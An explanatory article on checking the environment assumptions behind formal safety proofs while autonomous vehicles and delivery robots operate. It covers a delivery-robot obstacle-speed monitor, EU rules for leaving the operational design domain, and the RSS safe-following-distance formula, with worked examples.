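# Closing the reality gap: checking design-time environment assumptions at runtime in autonomous vehicles

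## The gap between a verified model and the road

Engineers design an autonomous vehicle using a model of the vehicle and its surroundings. The reality gap is the difference between that model and what the vehicle meets in operation. A mathematical proof of safety is the strongest evidence engineers can offer before a vehicle drives, but it applies only to the model. For example, a proof that a delivery robot never drives into a moving obstacle may assume a maximum speed for obstacles, and somebody on the pavement may run faster. One response is to record the proof's assumptions, check them while the vehicle drives, and bring the vehicle to a safe stop if a check fails. Researchers have tried this on simulated robots, driving software and a parcel delivery vehicle. Robotaxi incidents between 2023 and 2026 are relevant to the safe stop, because a stopped car can itself be a hazard.

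### What a proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematical methods to show that a system meets a precise specification. It needs a model of the system and a property that the model should have, such as "the vehicle is never moving when a collision occurs". Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, describes model checking, a common technique in which a program checks whether the property holds in every state of the model. The model is often a finite-state machine, a list of the situations a system can be in and the permitted steps between them. If the search finishes without finding a violation, the property holds for everything the model can do, a guarantee that no number of test drives can provide.

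A model's state space grows quickly. Ten road users, each in one of a hundred possible positions, give 10²⁰ combinations, even without speeds or weather. Luckcuck names this "state space explosion" as one of the two obvious overheads of model checking, along with the labour of writing the specification.

The model of the surroundings therefore has to be small, even though real roads are complex. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that nobody can enumerate every possible driving situation. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, by Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), starts from the same premise and verifies a simulated delivery robot against an assumed top speed for obstacles. According to *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018), formal models of robots often ignore the environment or treat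 it as static and known in advance, and attempts to make them more realistic often produce models too large to verify. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey by Luckcuck and colleagues, goes further and holds that models never come close enough to the real world to ensure that their results transfer.

A poor model of the environment can make verification results misleading. *Temporal Runtime Verification using Monadic Difference Logic* (2007) points out that a model checker may accept or reject a property because of runs that exist in the model but would never occur in practice. Situations that the modeller left out are more worrying for safety, because the model checker never examines them.

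### Two uses of "reality gap"

Luckcuck uses "reality gap" for the difference between design-time models of the environment and the real world, and considers the environment arguably the biggest external challenge. Roboticists also use the term more narrowly, for the difference between a simulator and reality. *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024), a workshop report, uses this narrower gap to partly explain why faults appear in the field after extensive simulation, and why some faults found in simulation are unlikely to occur in the field. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) surveys its causes and remedies. The two meanings overlap because a simulator is also a model, but the remedies differ. Better simulation narrows the gap before deployment, while runtime checks are meant to detect when the remaining gap matters.

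*Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design* (Di Placido, Ferry and Deantoni, 2026) defines the gap as the difference between expected and observed behaviour, and notes that its effect can be neutral, positive or negative. (A cyber-physical system is one in which software acts on the physical world through sensors and motors, such as a car or a robot.) In the paper's own case, the effect was negative. A very small drone had to follow the walls of an apartment while keeping at least 200 mm away. Its localisation system reported a distance of 210 mm when the real distance was 190 mm, so the controller carried on, and the drone repeatedly hit the wall. The researchers observed no programming fault. A proof about that controller could still have been correct, as long as it concerned the reported distance rather than the real one.

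### Checking the drive that is happening

In runtime verification, a monitor, usually a small program, compares events or measurements from the running system with a formal specification. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), the report of a European research network, notes that model checking considers all possible executions of a system, while runtime verification considers only one. Runtime verification therefore supports a much smaller claim, but the execution it checks takes place on the real road, under any conditions the modeller forgot.

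Luckcuck gives three reasons for using runtime verification. First, the vehicle can check assumptions and abstractions during operation, which helps when engineers cannot model its surroundings accurately enough. Second, monitors are usually simpler than the systems they watch, and engineers can verify a monitor's specification separately. Third, engineers can often reuse a specification from the design-time proof, which saves work because he regards writing specifications as the bottleneck in most uses of formal methods. For example, they could formalise the skills a human must show in a driving test, check the driving software against them before release, and keep checking the car against the same specification on the road. A car could lose its "licence" if it stopped meeting its requirements, whether because of a software fault or the reality gap.

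He acknowledges that monitoring takes extra memory, processor time and possibly network bandwidth, and warns that a carelessly built monitor could delay the system it protects. One remedy is predictive runtime verification, in which the monitor uses a specification of the system's possible behaviour to calculate when a property will stay satisfied, and pauses during that time. His position paper gives no measurements of any of this. His claim that runtime verification "bridges" the gap is also a little generous. A monitor can reveal a mismatch in the quantities it receives but doesn't remove it, and somebody still has to decide what the vehicle should do about it.

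Software can behave differently from its model, just as the environment can. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses runtime monitoring to extend guarantees proved for an abstract model to the actual program.

Runtime monitoring also has a logical limit, because a monitor can check only the part of the drive that has already happened, and usually only some of that. For this reason, *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), uses three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. For example, the assumption that no obstacle will ever move faster than 2 metres per second is false once a single obstacle exceeds that speed. If the monitor detects only slow pedestrians, the verdict stays inconclusive for as long as the drive lasts, because the next one may run.

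### The bridge from model to road

What exactly does a vehicle lose when an assumption fails? Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give a formula that answers this. They distinguish four things:

- *w*, the real system;
- *e*, the conditions it meets in operation, such as lighting, weather and human behaviour;
- *m*, the model of the system;
- *x*, the material engineers used at design time, such as training data and calibration logs.

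An abstract guarantee, written Ĝ, is a property of the model and the design-time material. An operational guarantee, G, is a property of the real system in its real surroundings. An assumption, A, concerns all four together, the combination *u* = (*w*, *e*, *m*, *x*), and it must be a statement that could turn out true and could turn out false. The relationship is then:

(*m*, *x* ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (*u* ⊨ A) ⇒ (*w*, *e* ⊨ G)

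The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The formula means that if the model satisfies the abstract guarantee, and the assumption holds for this model and this world, then the real system satisfies the guarantee. For the delivery robot, Ĝ is the proved statement that the modelled robot is always at rest when it touches an obstacle. The assumption A includes the statement that real obstacles move no faster than modelled ones. G is the same safety property for the real robot.

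The formula is an implication from A to G, so when the assumption A is false, G may be true or false. For example, an obstacle that exceeds the assumed speed limit may be moving away from the robot, or the robot may already be standing still. The vehicle can no longer be counted as safe, but it isn't necessarily about to crash. An alarm is false only if the assumption held all along, so an alarm that isn't followed by a collision is not necessarily a false alarm.

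The formula is useful to investigators because if a collision happens despite a sound proof that ruled it out, some assumption in A was false. A includes everything the proof needs, so the false assumption may be one that nobody wrote down and that a monitor therefore could not check.

### Which assumptions researchers write down

Li and colleagues also extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 (43 on verification, 36 on control, 25 on runtime assurance). They labeled the assumptions with 14 tags, which they grouped into four categories. An assumption could have several tags, so the percentages below are shares of the 637 tag uses, not of the 423 assumptions.

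| Category | What the assumptions concern | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | the chosen abstraction, the model's fidelity, properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | the environment and other agents, human behaviour, faults and tampering, fixed tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical | physical dynamics, limits of the actuators, starting states, timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | sensing and perception | 8.5% |

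The most common tag, at 35.5%, covers properties of the mathematical abstraction. Model fidelity is second at 14.3%. Assumptions about the environment and other agents, which would include most statements about other road users, make up 7.1%, or about 45 of the 637.

Assumptions about sensing and perception are the most neglected relative to their importance. Safety is the most frequent guarantee in the survey, yet perception assumptions make up a smaller share of the assumptions for safety than for performance or feasibility (whether a workable plan exists at all). Li and colleagues infer that many analyses take accurate sensing for granted. Most authors also fold their assumptions about neural networks into general statements about the model. One paper in the survey is more precise, proving safety on the condition that at most *k* of any *m* consecutive measurements go missing. A monitor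 could check this condition by counting the missing measurements.

These figures cover academic papers on cyber-physical systems in general, not the practices of vehicle makers. Li and colleagues concede that their broad "abstraction" tag may include assumptions about sensing, that their search probably favoured modelling and verification papers, and that page limits may partly explain why papers leave assumptions unstated. They also excluded research on human-machine interaction, which partly explains the low count for human behaviour. Even so, a team that wanted to monitor the assumptions behind a published proof would often have to work out the sensing assumptions itself.

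### Which assumptions a vehicle can check

A precisely stated assumption may still be impossible to check. Bollig works through small systems in which an observer cannot see an error directly and must infer it from other signals. In some, the signals change in the same step as the error or a fixed number of steps later. In one system they always change eventually, but there is no upper limit on the delay. In another, runs with the error look identical to runs without it, so the observer can never detect it. The assumptions behind a driving proof differ in much the same way in whether, and how soon, a violation can be detected.

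The vehicle directly measures the gap to the car ahead throughout the drive, so a monitor can compare each measurement with the required minimum before anything goes wrong.

Any calculation of a safe following distance needs an upper bound on how hard the car ahead will brake. The vehicle behind can measure the actual braking only once it has begun, so a monitor cannot detect that the bound was too low until then. Whether its alarm still helps depends on how much spare distance remains between the cars.

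Other assumptions cannot be observed on board. The drone's localisation error was 20 mm, and its onboard data could not distinguish a wrong reading of 210 mm from a correct one. The same problem arises when the perception software misses a pedestrian, because the data then contain no object for a monitor to examine. The survey found that authors seldom spell out sensing and perception assumptions, which are also among the hardest for a vehicle to check by itself.

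Di Placido and colleagues point out that engineers can place probes in the environment as well as in the machine. They confirmed the drone's fault afterwards from execution traces. They propose a design-time repair that replaces the single distance estimate with an interval and keeps the drone further from the wall when the localisation error grows. The drone still could not verify its own position, but it would rely on a weaker assumption that is more likely to be true.

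### Leaving the operational design domain

Manufacturers also set coarser conditions on where and when a vehicle may drive itself. The operating conditions for which they design an automated driving system are called its operational design domain (ODD). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, lists conditions that the system must recognise, including rain and snow, fog, time of day, light, lane markings, road category and, where it applies, geographical area. The manufacturer sets the boundaries for these conditions. Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, call the situation a vehicle actually meets its "current operational domain". They built a tool that translates descriptions of both domains into logic so that a solver can check whether the current one lies within the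 ODD.

Leaving the ODD is different from violating an assumption inside it. If a car is designed only for dry weather, rain puts it outside its ODD, even if every nearby driver behaves as the safety proof assumes. On a dry day on an approved street, the car is inside its ODD, but the proof no longer covers it if a cyclist rides faster than the proof allows for.

EU law sets different duties for leaving the operational design domain (ODD) and for critical situations inside it. The system must be able to anticipate exits from the ODD. At the boundary, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Inside the ODD, it must cope with all reasonably foreseeable critical situations, by emergency braking or evasive steering where necessary. The car must therefore handle the fast cyclist, and a manufacturer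 who responds to such cases with a safe stop is making an engineering choice that the boundary rule does not require.

The distinction is less clear than this suggests. An ODD may include characteristics of the traffic, so a manufacturer could include a speed limit for surrounding road users, and the same cyclist would then put the vehicle outside its ODD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) separates ODD monitoring from traditional safety monitoring but finds the ODD itself poorly defined, noting that engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain. A vehicle can also appear to leave its ODD when it has not, for example because of a brief localisation error. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) now allows an automated parking system to continue in such cases once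 it has confirmed that it is still inside its ODD.

### State, observe, decide, respond

According to *Defining the operating environment*, a University of York guidance page on assuring autonomous systems, developers should show that a vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) breaks this task into smaller steps in a safety argument for automated trucks driving between freight hubs. The truck has to classify the observed conditions correctly, declare an exit when they fall outside the permitted range, and respond to that declaration with a minimal risk manoeuvre. These steps depend on an earlier one, which is to write the condition down. All four also apply to assumptions inside the operational design domain (ODD), where each assumption has to be stated, observed,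 judged to hold or not, and acted on if it fails.

Stating an assumption means writing it so that a measurement could contradict it, for example as a top speed in metres per second. No measurement could contradict "other drivers behave reasonably", and Li and colleagues excluded statements of that sort from their survey.

Whether a vehicle can observe that an assumption has failed depends on its sensors and on whether the relevant quantity can be measured before, during or only after the danger. The vehicle then compares the observation with the stated condition, usually using a threshold, to decide whether the assumption still holds. A more lenient threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the detection delay, the time between an assumption becoming false and the alarm.

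The vehicle has to respond in the time left. For a minimal risk manoeuvre, EU rules set a target deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared, unless the system or vehicle has failed severely, and require the vehicle to stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. At that rate, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h needs about three and a half seconds and 24 metres to stop. Each half second of detection delay adds 7 metres.

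## A delivery robot that checks how fast obstacles move

Luckcuck illustrates runtime verification with an autonomous vehicle that, according to a design-time proof, always keeps a safe distance from other vehicles. If another vehicle comes closer than that during operation, the autonomous vehicle enters "a safe stop mode". The study he cites, by Aniculaesei and colleagues, is more modest. They simulated a delivery robot rather than a car, and their monitor checked the top speed of obstacles rather than a following distance. For its safe stop, the slow robot braked to a standstill in its lane. The study is still a good place to start because readers need only simple arithmetic to follow it from the written assumption to the braking response.

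### Passive safety

The robot's safety property comes from research on self-driving cars. Maček, Vasquez and colleagues wrote *Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios* (2008) shortly after the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race in which 11 self-driving vehicles shared the streets with 50 human drivers and two of the competitors collided. They complained that developers of collision avoidance hardly ever stated what they meant by safety or the conditions under which their methods worked. Their planner accepts the next movement only if the vehicle could still brake to a full stop afterwards without hitting anything, a level of safety they called "passive". The stricter "passive friendly" level also leaves the obstacles enough room to avoid a collision themselves.

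Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012), in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views*, define passive safety as a guarantee that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. They choose this limited guarantee on the principle "better guarantee less than guarantee nothing". They argue that nobody can rule out every collision for a robot that sees only part of its surroundings and doesn't know how the objects around it will move.

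It is a weak guarantee, because a robot that never moves satisfies it, and so does one that has stopped when somebody hits it with a trolley. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) gives two reasons for accepting it. If everything that moves in an area is passively safe, there are no collisions. If some obstacles are careless or malicious, the robot is at least standing still when it is hit, which limits the impact.

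Bouraine and colleagues also say that a passively safe robot must avoid what they call a braking inevitable collision state, in which it will collide before it stops, however it brakes. Whether a robot is in such a state depends on how fast obstacles can move, so their method needs an upper limit on obstacle speed. Several other methods that Aniculaesei and colleagues review need one too. Aniculaesei and colleagues' contribution was to treat this limit as an explicit assumption that could be false, and to check it while the robot drives.

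### The design-time proof

They modelled the robot and the obstacles in UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata. A timed automaton is a finite-state machine with clocks, so a model can include how long things take. The robot's automaton has five states: idle, accelerate, drive, brake and stop. The robot accelerates to its maximum speed, holds it, and brakes when it detects a possible collision or nears its destination.

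Each time an obstacle moves, its automaton can assign it any speed above zero, up to a fixed maximum. The model checker therefore covers every sequence of speeds within that limit, including slow movement followed by sudden acceleration, but no speeds above it. The robot and the obstacles are points on a grid of lanes. A moving obstacle can pass straight through the robot's point, which represents the obstacle getting past the robot.

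In slightly simplified notation, the safety property is:

A□ ∀*i*: (*yᵢ* = *y* ∧ *xᵢ* > *x* ∧ *xᵢ* − *x* ≤ 1) ⇒ *v* = 0

Here *y* is the robot's lane, *x* its position along the lane and *v* its speed, while *yᵢ* and *xᵢ* are the lane and position of obstacle *i*. The sign A□ means "at every moment of every possible run", and ∀*i* means "for every obstacle". The formula means that whenever an obstacle is in the robot's lane and directly in front of it, the robot is standing still. This property holds in the model as long as the obstacles' actual top speed is no higher than the robot assumes.

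The formula covers only obstacles ahead, so a robot could set off again while an obstacle was level with it without violating the formula. Aniculaesei's doctoral thesis, *Engineering of Safety in Automated Safety-Critical Systems* (2024), develops the same example and closes this gap. It requires the robot to stand still while an obstacle in its lane is within a set distance on either side.

### The trigger distance

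The assumed top speed determines how early the robot brakes. The robot starts braking when a moving obstacle in its lane is closer than the trigger distance *d*:

*d* = *v* · *t* + *v*ₒ · *t* + *b*

- *v* · *t* is the robot's speed times its braking time, the distance the robot covers while braking.
- *v*ₒ · *t* is the assumed top speed of obstacles times the same braking time, the distance an obstacle can cover towards the robot in the meantime.
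- *b* is a buffer, which the researchers set by experiment. The robot needs it because it receives an obstacle's position one time step late.

For a stationary obstacle, the middle term drops out.

Suppose a robot drives at 0.5 m/s and needs 2 seconds to brake, with a buffer of 0.1 m and an assumed obstacle speed of 0.2 m/s (illustrative numbers, not from the study). Its trigger distance is 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 = 1.5 m. If an obstacle actually approaches at 0.3 m/s, the robot needs 1.7 m, so braking at 1.5 m starts 0.2 m too late.

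The formula is cautious because it treats the robot as moving at full speed for the whole braking time. A robot that slowed down evenly would cover only half that distance, 0.5 m instead of 1 m. The formula therefore guarantees that the robot will stop in time for obstacles moving at speeds up to the limits calculated below, but a somewhat faster obstacle would not necessarily cause a collision.

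### The monitor and its reaction radius

While the robot drives, the monitor compares the speed of each obstacle it observes with the top speed assumed for obstacles. If an obstacle inside a set radius exceeds that speed, the robot brakes immediately, even if the obstacle is still beyond the trigger distance. Aniculaesei and colleagues call the area inside this radius the reaction area, which can be smaller than the area the sensors cover.

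The trigger-distance formula also gives the highest obstacle speed for which a reaction radius *r* is large enough. The robot has to be able to stop within *r*, so the obstacle's speed can be at most (*r* − *b*) / *t* − *v*. For the illustrative robot and a radius of 1.7 m, this is (1.7 − 0.1) / 2 − 0.5 = 0.3 m/s, and the formula gives no guarantee for faster obstacles.

| Reaction radius | Fastest obstacle for which the formula guarantees a stop in time |
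|---|---|
| 1.3 m | 0.1 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 1.7 m | 0.3 m/s |
| 1.9 m | 0.4 m/s |

Engineers could get the same protection without a monitor by assuming 0.3 m/s from the start. The robot would then brake at 1.7 m for every moving obstacle. With the monitor, it brakes at 1.7 m only for obstacles that exceed 0.2 m/s, and at 1.5 m for the others. The difference is small here, but it grows with the assumed speed. To allow for people walking at 1.4 m/s, the illustrative robot would have to brake at 3.9 m, and in a busy corridor it would rarely move.

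A higher assumed speed can also make the proof harder. In a model with three moving obstacles, Aniculaesei raised the speed limit from 2 to 3 grid units per step, and UPPAAL ran out of memory before it finished. Engineers therefore have two reasons to keep the assumed speed low and let a monitor deal with some of the faster obstacles.

Driving more slowly is another option. Maček and colleagues calculate braking time as speed divided by maximum deceleration, so halving the speed halves the braking time. At 0.25 m/s, the illustrative robot brakes in 1 second, and a reaction radius of 1.7 m is enough for obstacles moving at up to 1.35 m/s, roughly walking pace. The robot in the UPPAAL model can continue at reduced speed when that is safe. A monitor's alarm could trigger this slowdown instead of a full stop.

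### Results in simulation

For the runtime tests, the researchers rewrote the automata as a Python program and ran it in a robot simulator. They kept the obstacle's assumed top speed at 0.2 m/s, varied its actual top speed and the reaction radius, and counted collisions.

The robot stopped in time, as the proof predicted, when the obstacle kept to the assumed limit and the radius was large enough. With a suitable radius, it also avoided collisions with some obstacles that exceeded the limit, so the monitor kept the robot safe in some conditions the proof didn't cover. The researchers write that they could "ensure" the safety property in this extra range, but their evidence is a set of test runs rather than a proof.

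Collisions still occurred when the obstacle moved faster than assumed, even if the radius was large enough for the assumed speed. They also occurred when the obstacle stayed within the assumed speed limit but the radius was too small. In the second case, the robot did not meet another condition of the proof, which requires it to react to an obstacle at the trigger distance or further away. The monitor checks only the assumption about obstacle speed, which still held, so it gave no protection against these collisions.

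The paper misstates what an alarm means. In its introductory example, the assumed top speed of obstacles is 0.2 m/s, but they reach 0.25 m/s. According to the paper, the monitor then detects "that the assumption is invalid and hence that P is violated", where P is the safety property. But a false assumption only removes the guarantee that P holds. P can still hold, as it did in the study's own collision-free runs with obstacles above the limit. Aniculaesei's thesis corrects this error.

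The tests were also narrow, with one moving obstacle that approached the robot head-on in a single lane. The robot can change lanes in the UPPAAL model, but the researchers left this out of the program. The robot could not turn or reverse, and nothing overtook it or crossed its path. The assumed top speed for obstacles, 0.2 m/s, is about a seventh of normal walking pace, so the robot would count almost any pedestrian as violating the assumption.

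The researchers also translated the automata into Python by hand and did not prove the translation correct, so the proof does not cover programming mistakes. They list a verified automatic translation, several moving obstacles and sideways movement as future work.

### Enough time and space to stop

An alarm helps only if the robot can still stop in time when it responds, meaning it is not already in what Bouraine and colleagues call a braking inevitable collision state. During any detection delay, the gap between the robot and the obstacle shrinks at their combined speed.

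In the illustrative example, an obstacle approaching at 0.25 m/s requires a reaction radius of 1.6 m. A radius of 1.7 m leaves a margin of 0.1 m, which the robot and the obstacle cover together in 0.13 seconds. If the obstacle approaches at 0.3 m/s, there is no margin and, by the formula, the robot can tolerate no delay. To tolerate half a second of delay at that obstacle speed, the robot would need a radius of 2.1 m. Some delay is unavoidable, because a sensor that measures positions needs at least two readings to give a speed, and more if the readings are noisy.

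The thesis accounts for part of this delay by including a reaction time in the calculation of the trigger distance. This is the time needed to record the sensor data, process it and send a command to the motors. Meanwhile, the robot continues at its current speed and the obstacle keeps approaching. For the illustrative robot, each tenth of a second of reaction time adds 7 cm to the trigger distance.

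Two example runs in the thesis show how much a single time step can matter. Obstacles are assumed to move at most 2 grid units per step. The robot is driving at 4 units per step towards an obstacle in its own lane. An obstacle in the neighbouring lane speeds up to 3 units per step, which sets off the monitor at step 1. In one run the robot brakes on this alarm, and in the other it ignores the alarm and brakes one step later, when the obstacle in its own lane comes within the trigger distance.

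| Step | Braking on the alarm: robot's position and speed | Obstacle's position | Braking one step later: robot's position and speed | Obstacle's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26, speed 4 | 50 | 26, speed 4 | 50 |
| 1 | 30, speed 3 | 48 | 30, speed 4 | 48 |
| 2 | 33, speed 2 | 45 | 34, speed 3 | 45 |
| 3 | 35, speed 1 | 42 | 37, speed 2 | 42 |
| 4 | 36, speed 0 | 38 | 39, speed 1 | 40 |

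The robot that brakes when the alarm is raised is at rest at step 4, with the obstacle 2 units away. The robot that brakes later is still moving when the obstacle is 1 unit away, which violates the safety property. It fails even though its obstacle moves only 2 units in the last step, while the other robot's obstacle moves 4.

The obstacle that set off the alarm was in another lane and never endangered the robot. Its speed gave early warning that obstacles in this place could move faster than assumed. But a robot that brakes on every such alarm will also stop for fast obstacles that would have passed it harmlessly, and each stop delays it.

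The robot also needs a rule for when to start driving again. The thesis defines the monitored quantity as the highest speed observed for any obstacle since the start of the run. Read literally, this definition means that a single fast obstacle would keep the alarm on for the rest of the trip. But in the example, the alarm ends two steps after the robot has stopped, once the fast obstacles have passed. The example evidently considers only the obstacles currently in view, which is more practical.

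Some violations happen too late for any monitor of this kind to help. Suppose an obstacle approaches the illustrative robot at 0.2 m/s, and speeds up to 0.3 m/s only after the robot starts braking at 1.5 m. The monitor raises an alarm, but the robot is already braking and can do nothing more. A larger reaction radius would not have helped, because the obstacle was still within the assumed speed limit when it crossed that radius. The robot would have needed spare distance from the start, either by assuming a higher obstacle speed or by driving more slowly.

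An obstacle that comes out of a doorway close to the robot poses a similar problem, because neither the trigger distance nor the monitor applies to obstacles the robot cannot see. Bouraine and colleagues assume that an obstacle could emerge from the edge of the robot's field of view at top speed, and they require that the robot always be able to stop before the obstacle reaches it. This still relies on an assumed top speed, but not on seeing the obstacle early enough.

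### Tests in a hospital corridor

The thesis also reports tests with a real robot on a ward of the Katharinenhospital in Stuttgart. The robot carried a package from the waiting room to the coffee kitchen along a single corridor. Project staff played the nurses and visitors to avoid insurance problems and keep out of the real nurses' way. The robot drove at up to 0.2 m/s and assumed the same top speed for obstacles. Aniculaesei tested nine combinations of sensor range and actual obstacle speed ten times each and recorded how often the robot violated its safety property.

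| Sensor range | Obstacles up to 0.2 m/s | Obstacles up to 0.25 m/s | Obstacles up to 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m | not tested | not tested | no violations |
| 1.5 m | no violations | some violations | more violations |
| 1.4 m | not tested | some violations | more violations |
| 1.3 m | not tested | not tested | some violations |
| 1.2 m | not tested | some violations | more violations |

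The results broadly agree with the simulation. No violations occurred in the one combination where the assumption was true. Where it was false, violations were more frequent the more the obstacles exceeded the assumed speed. With obstacles moving at up to 0.3 m/s, increasing the sensor range from 1.5 m to 1.6 m eliminated violations. But more range did not always help. At 1.4 m, the robot did no better than at 1.3 m with the faster obstacles, or than at 1.2 m with the slower ones.

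Chance may explain such irregularities, because the obstacles changed speed at random and ten runs is a small sample. A robot that violated its safety property in a quarter of all runs would still complete ten runs without a violation about 6% of the time. The lack of violations at 1.6 m is therefore weak evidence that this range is sufficient. The tests also didn't include a comparison with the monitor switched off, so they don't show how many violations it prevented.

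## Safe following distance as a runtime check

A car following another on a motorway has much the same problem as the delivery robot. It has to brake early enough, and how early depends on what the other vehicle might do. But the car ahead also needs some distance to stop, so the follower can drive closer to it than to a stationary obstacle. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) calculated how close it can safely drive in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, and called their rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

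RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash, as long as other road users stay within stated limits. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop the others from driving into it. The rules start from common sense. Drivers should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way. They should take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another.

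The three researchers wanted a proof of safety because test driving would take too long. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. To show that a self-driving car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it for about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the planning software.

### Deriving the minimum gap

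The derivation assumes a single lane in which no car reverses. In the worst case, the lead car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The follower takes a moment to react, during which it may be accelerating, and then brakes until it stops.

During the response time *ρ*, the follower starts at speed *v*₁ and accelerates at *a*. It covers a distance of *v*₁ · *ρ* + ½ · *a* · *ρ*² and reaches a speed of *v*₁ + *a* · *ρ*.

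The follower then brakes to a stop. A car that slows evenly from speed *u* at a rate *b* takes *u*/*b* seconds to stop, at an average speed of *u*/2, so it covers *u*²/(2*b*). The follower brakes at *b*₁ from its slightly higher speed, *v*₁ + *a* · *ρ*, so its braking distance is (*v*₁ + *a* · *ρ*)² / (2 · *b*₁).

Meanwhile the lead car, braking at *b*₂ from speed *v*₂, covers *v*₂² / (2 · *b*₂). The follower can use this distance too, so it comes off the total:

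*d* = *v*₁ · *ρ* + ½ · *a* · *ρ*² + (*v*₁ + *a* · *ρ*)² / (2 · *b*₁) − *v*₂² / (2 · *b*₂)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. Each of the four parameters stands for an assumption:

| Parameter | Example value | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| *ρ* | 0.5 s | The follower starts braking within this time |
| *a* | 2 m/s² | The follower accelerates no harder than this before it brakes |
| *b*₁ | 6 m/s² | The follower can brake at least this hard |
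| *b*₂ | 8 m/s² | The lead car brakes no harder than this |

Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The follower covers 15.25 m and speeds up to 31 m/s before it brakes, then covers another 80.1 m while braking. The lead car covers 56.3 m. The minimum gap is therefore 15.25 + 80.1 − 56.3, or about 39 m.

A car can keep to this gap without predicting anything. If the gap falls below *d*, the follower must start braking within the response time, at *b*₁ or harder, and continue until the gap is long enough again or it has stopped. It must not set off while the gap is too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front. Each dangerous episode begins at a gap that is just long enough and ends without a collision, either at a safe gap or at a standstill, so the next episode begins in the same way. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023)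 confirms the result with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, and also proves that the rule is optimal.

The rule treats each pair of cars separately, which keeps the calculation small. A car with several neighbours works out an acceleration limit for each one and applies the strictest.

The safe-distance formula has no parameter for some of its assumptions. It assumes that the follower measures the gap and both speeds correctly, and that the lead car stops by braking. If the lead car instead runs into a stationary lorry, it stops almost at once, and the follower needs a gap of the full 95 m that it covers while reacting and braking.

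### The gap and the limit

On a wet road the follower may brake at only 4 m/s². If the lead car can still brake at 8 m/s², the minimum gap rises to about 79 m. If the wet road also limits the lead car, to 5 m/s², about 45 m is enough. The table shows what this means for a follower 50 m behind.

| Conditions | Follower brakes at least at | Lead car brakes at most at | Minimum gap | Is 50 m enough? |
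|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 39 m | yes |
| Only the follower brakes less well | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 79 m | no |
| Both cars brake less well | 4 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 45 m | yes |

A monitor set for the dry road compares 50 m with 39 m and raises no alarm in any of the three cases. This is dangerous in the second case, because if the lead car brakes as hard as it can, the follower hits it at about 15 m/s, or 55 km/h.

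The monitor has worked correctly, but it only tests the state of the traffic, by checking whether the gap is below the limit. A separate check is needed for the assumption that the limit is right for the current road and tyres. Luckcuck's example of an autonomous vehicle that stops when another comes too close is a check of the state. It can detect that the vehicle has left the situation the proof describes, but not that the required distance was wrong to begin with.

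The two checks also call for different responses. When the gap is too short, the follower should drop back. When a parameter is wrong, the follower should recalculate the minimum gap and adjust its speed, even if nothing around it has changed. In the 79 m case, it can slow to 26 m/s instead of stopping. If the lead car continues at 30 m/s, the minimum gap then falls to 48 m, so the existing 50 m is enough. Braking gently at 1 m/s², the follower reaches the lower speed in four seconds.

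### Which parameters a car can estimate

The response time and the acceleration limit are the easiest to check because they concern only the follower. The car can measure the time from a sensor reading to the rise in brake pressure, and its software can cap the acceleration. Increasing the response time from 0.5 to 1 second increases the safe gap on a dry road from 39 m to 60 m.

The follower's own braking limit is harder to estimate. Ordinary driving gives only a lower bound. A car that has just slowed at 2 m/s² can brake at least that hard, but it may not be able to brake at 6 m/s². It reaches its true limit only when its tyres start to slip, and by then it may need more grip than it has. Until then, it has to rely on indirect signs such as rain, temperature, or a wheel that spins briefly when the car accelerates. These signs justify assuming a lower braking limit but don't show exactly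 what the limit is.

The safe gap depends on why the follower's braking got worse, so even a perfect estimate of that braking would not determine whether the gap should be 79 m or 45 m. Rain affects both cars, though not necessarily equally. Worn tyres, a heavy load or a brake fault affect only the follower, so the lead car can still stop as quickly as before. Without evidence about the cause, the safe choice is 79 m.

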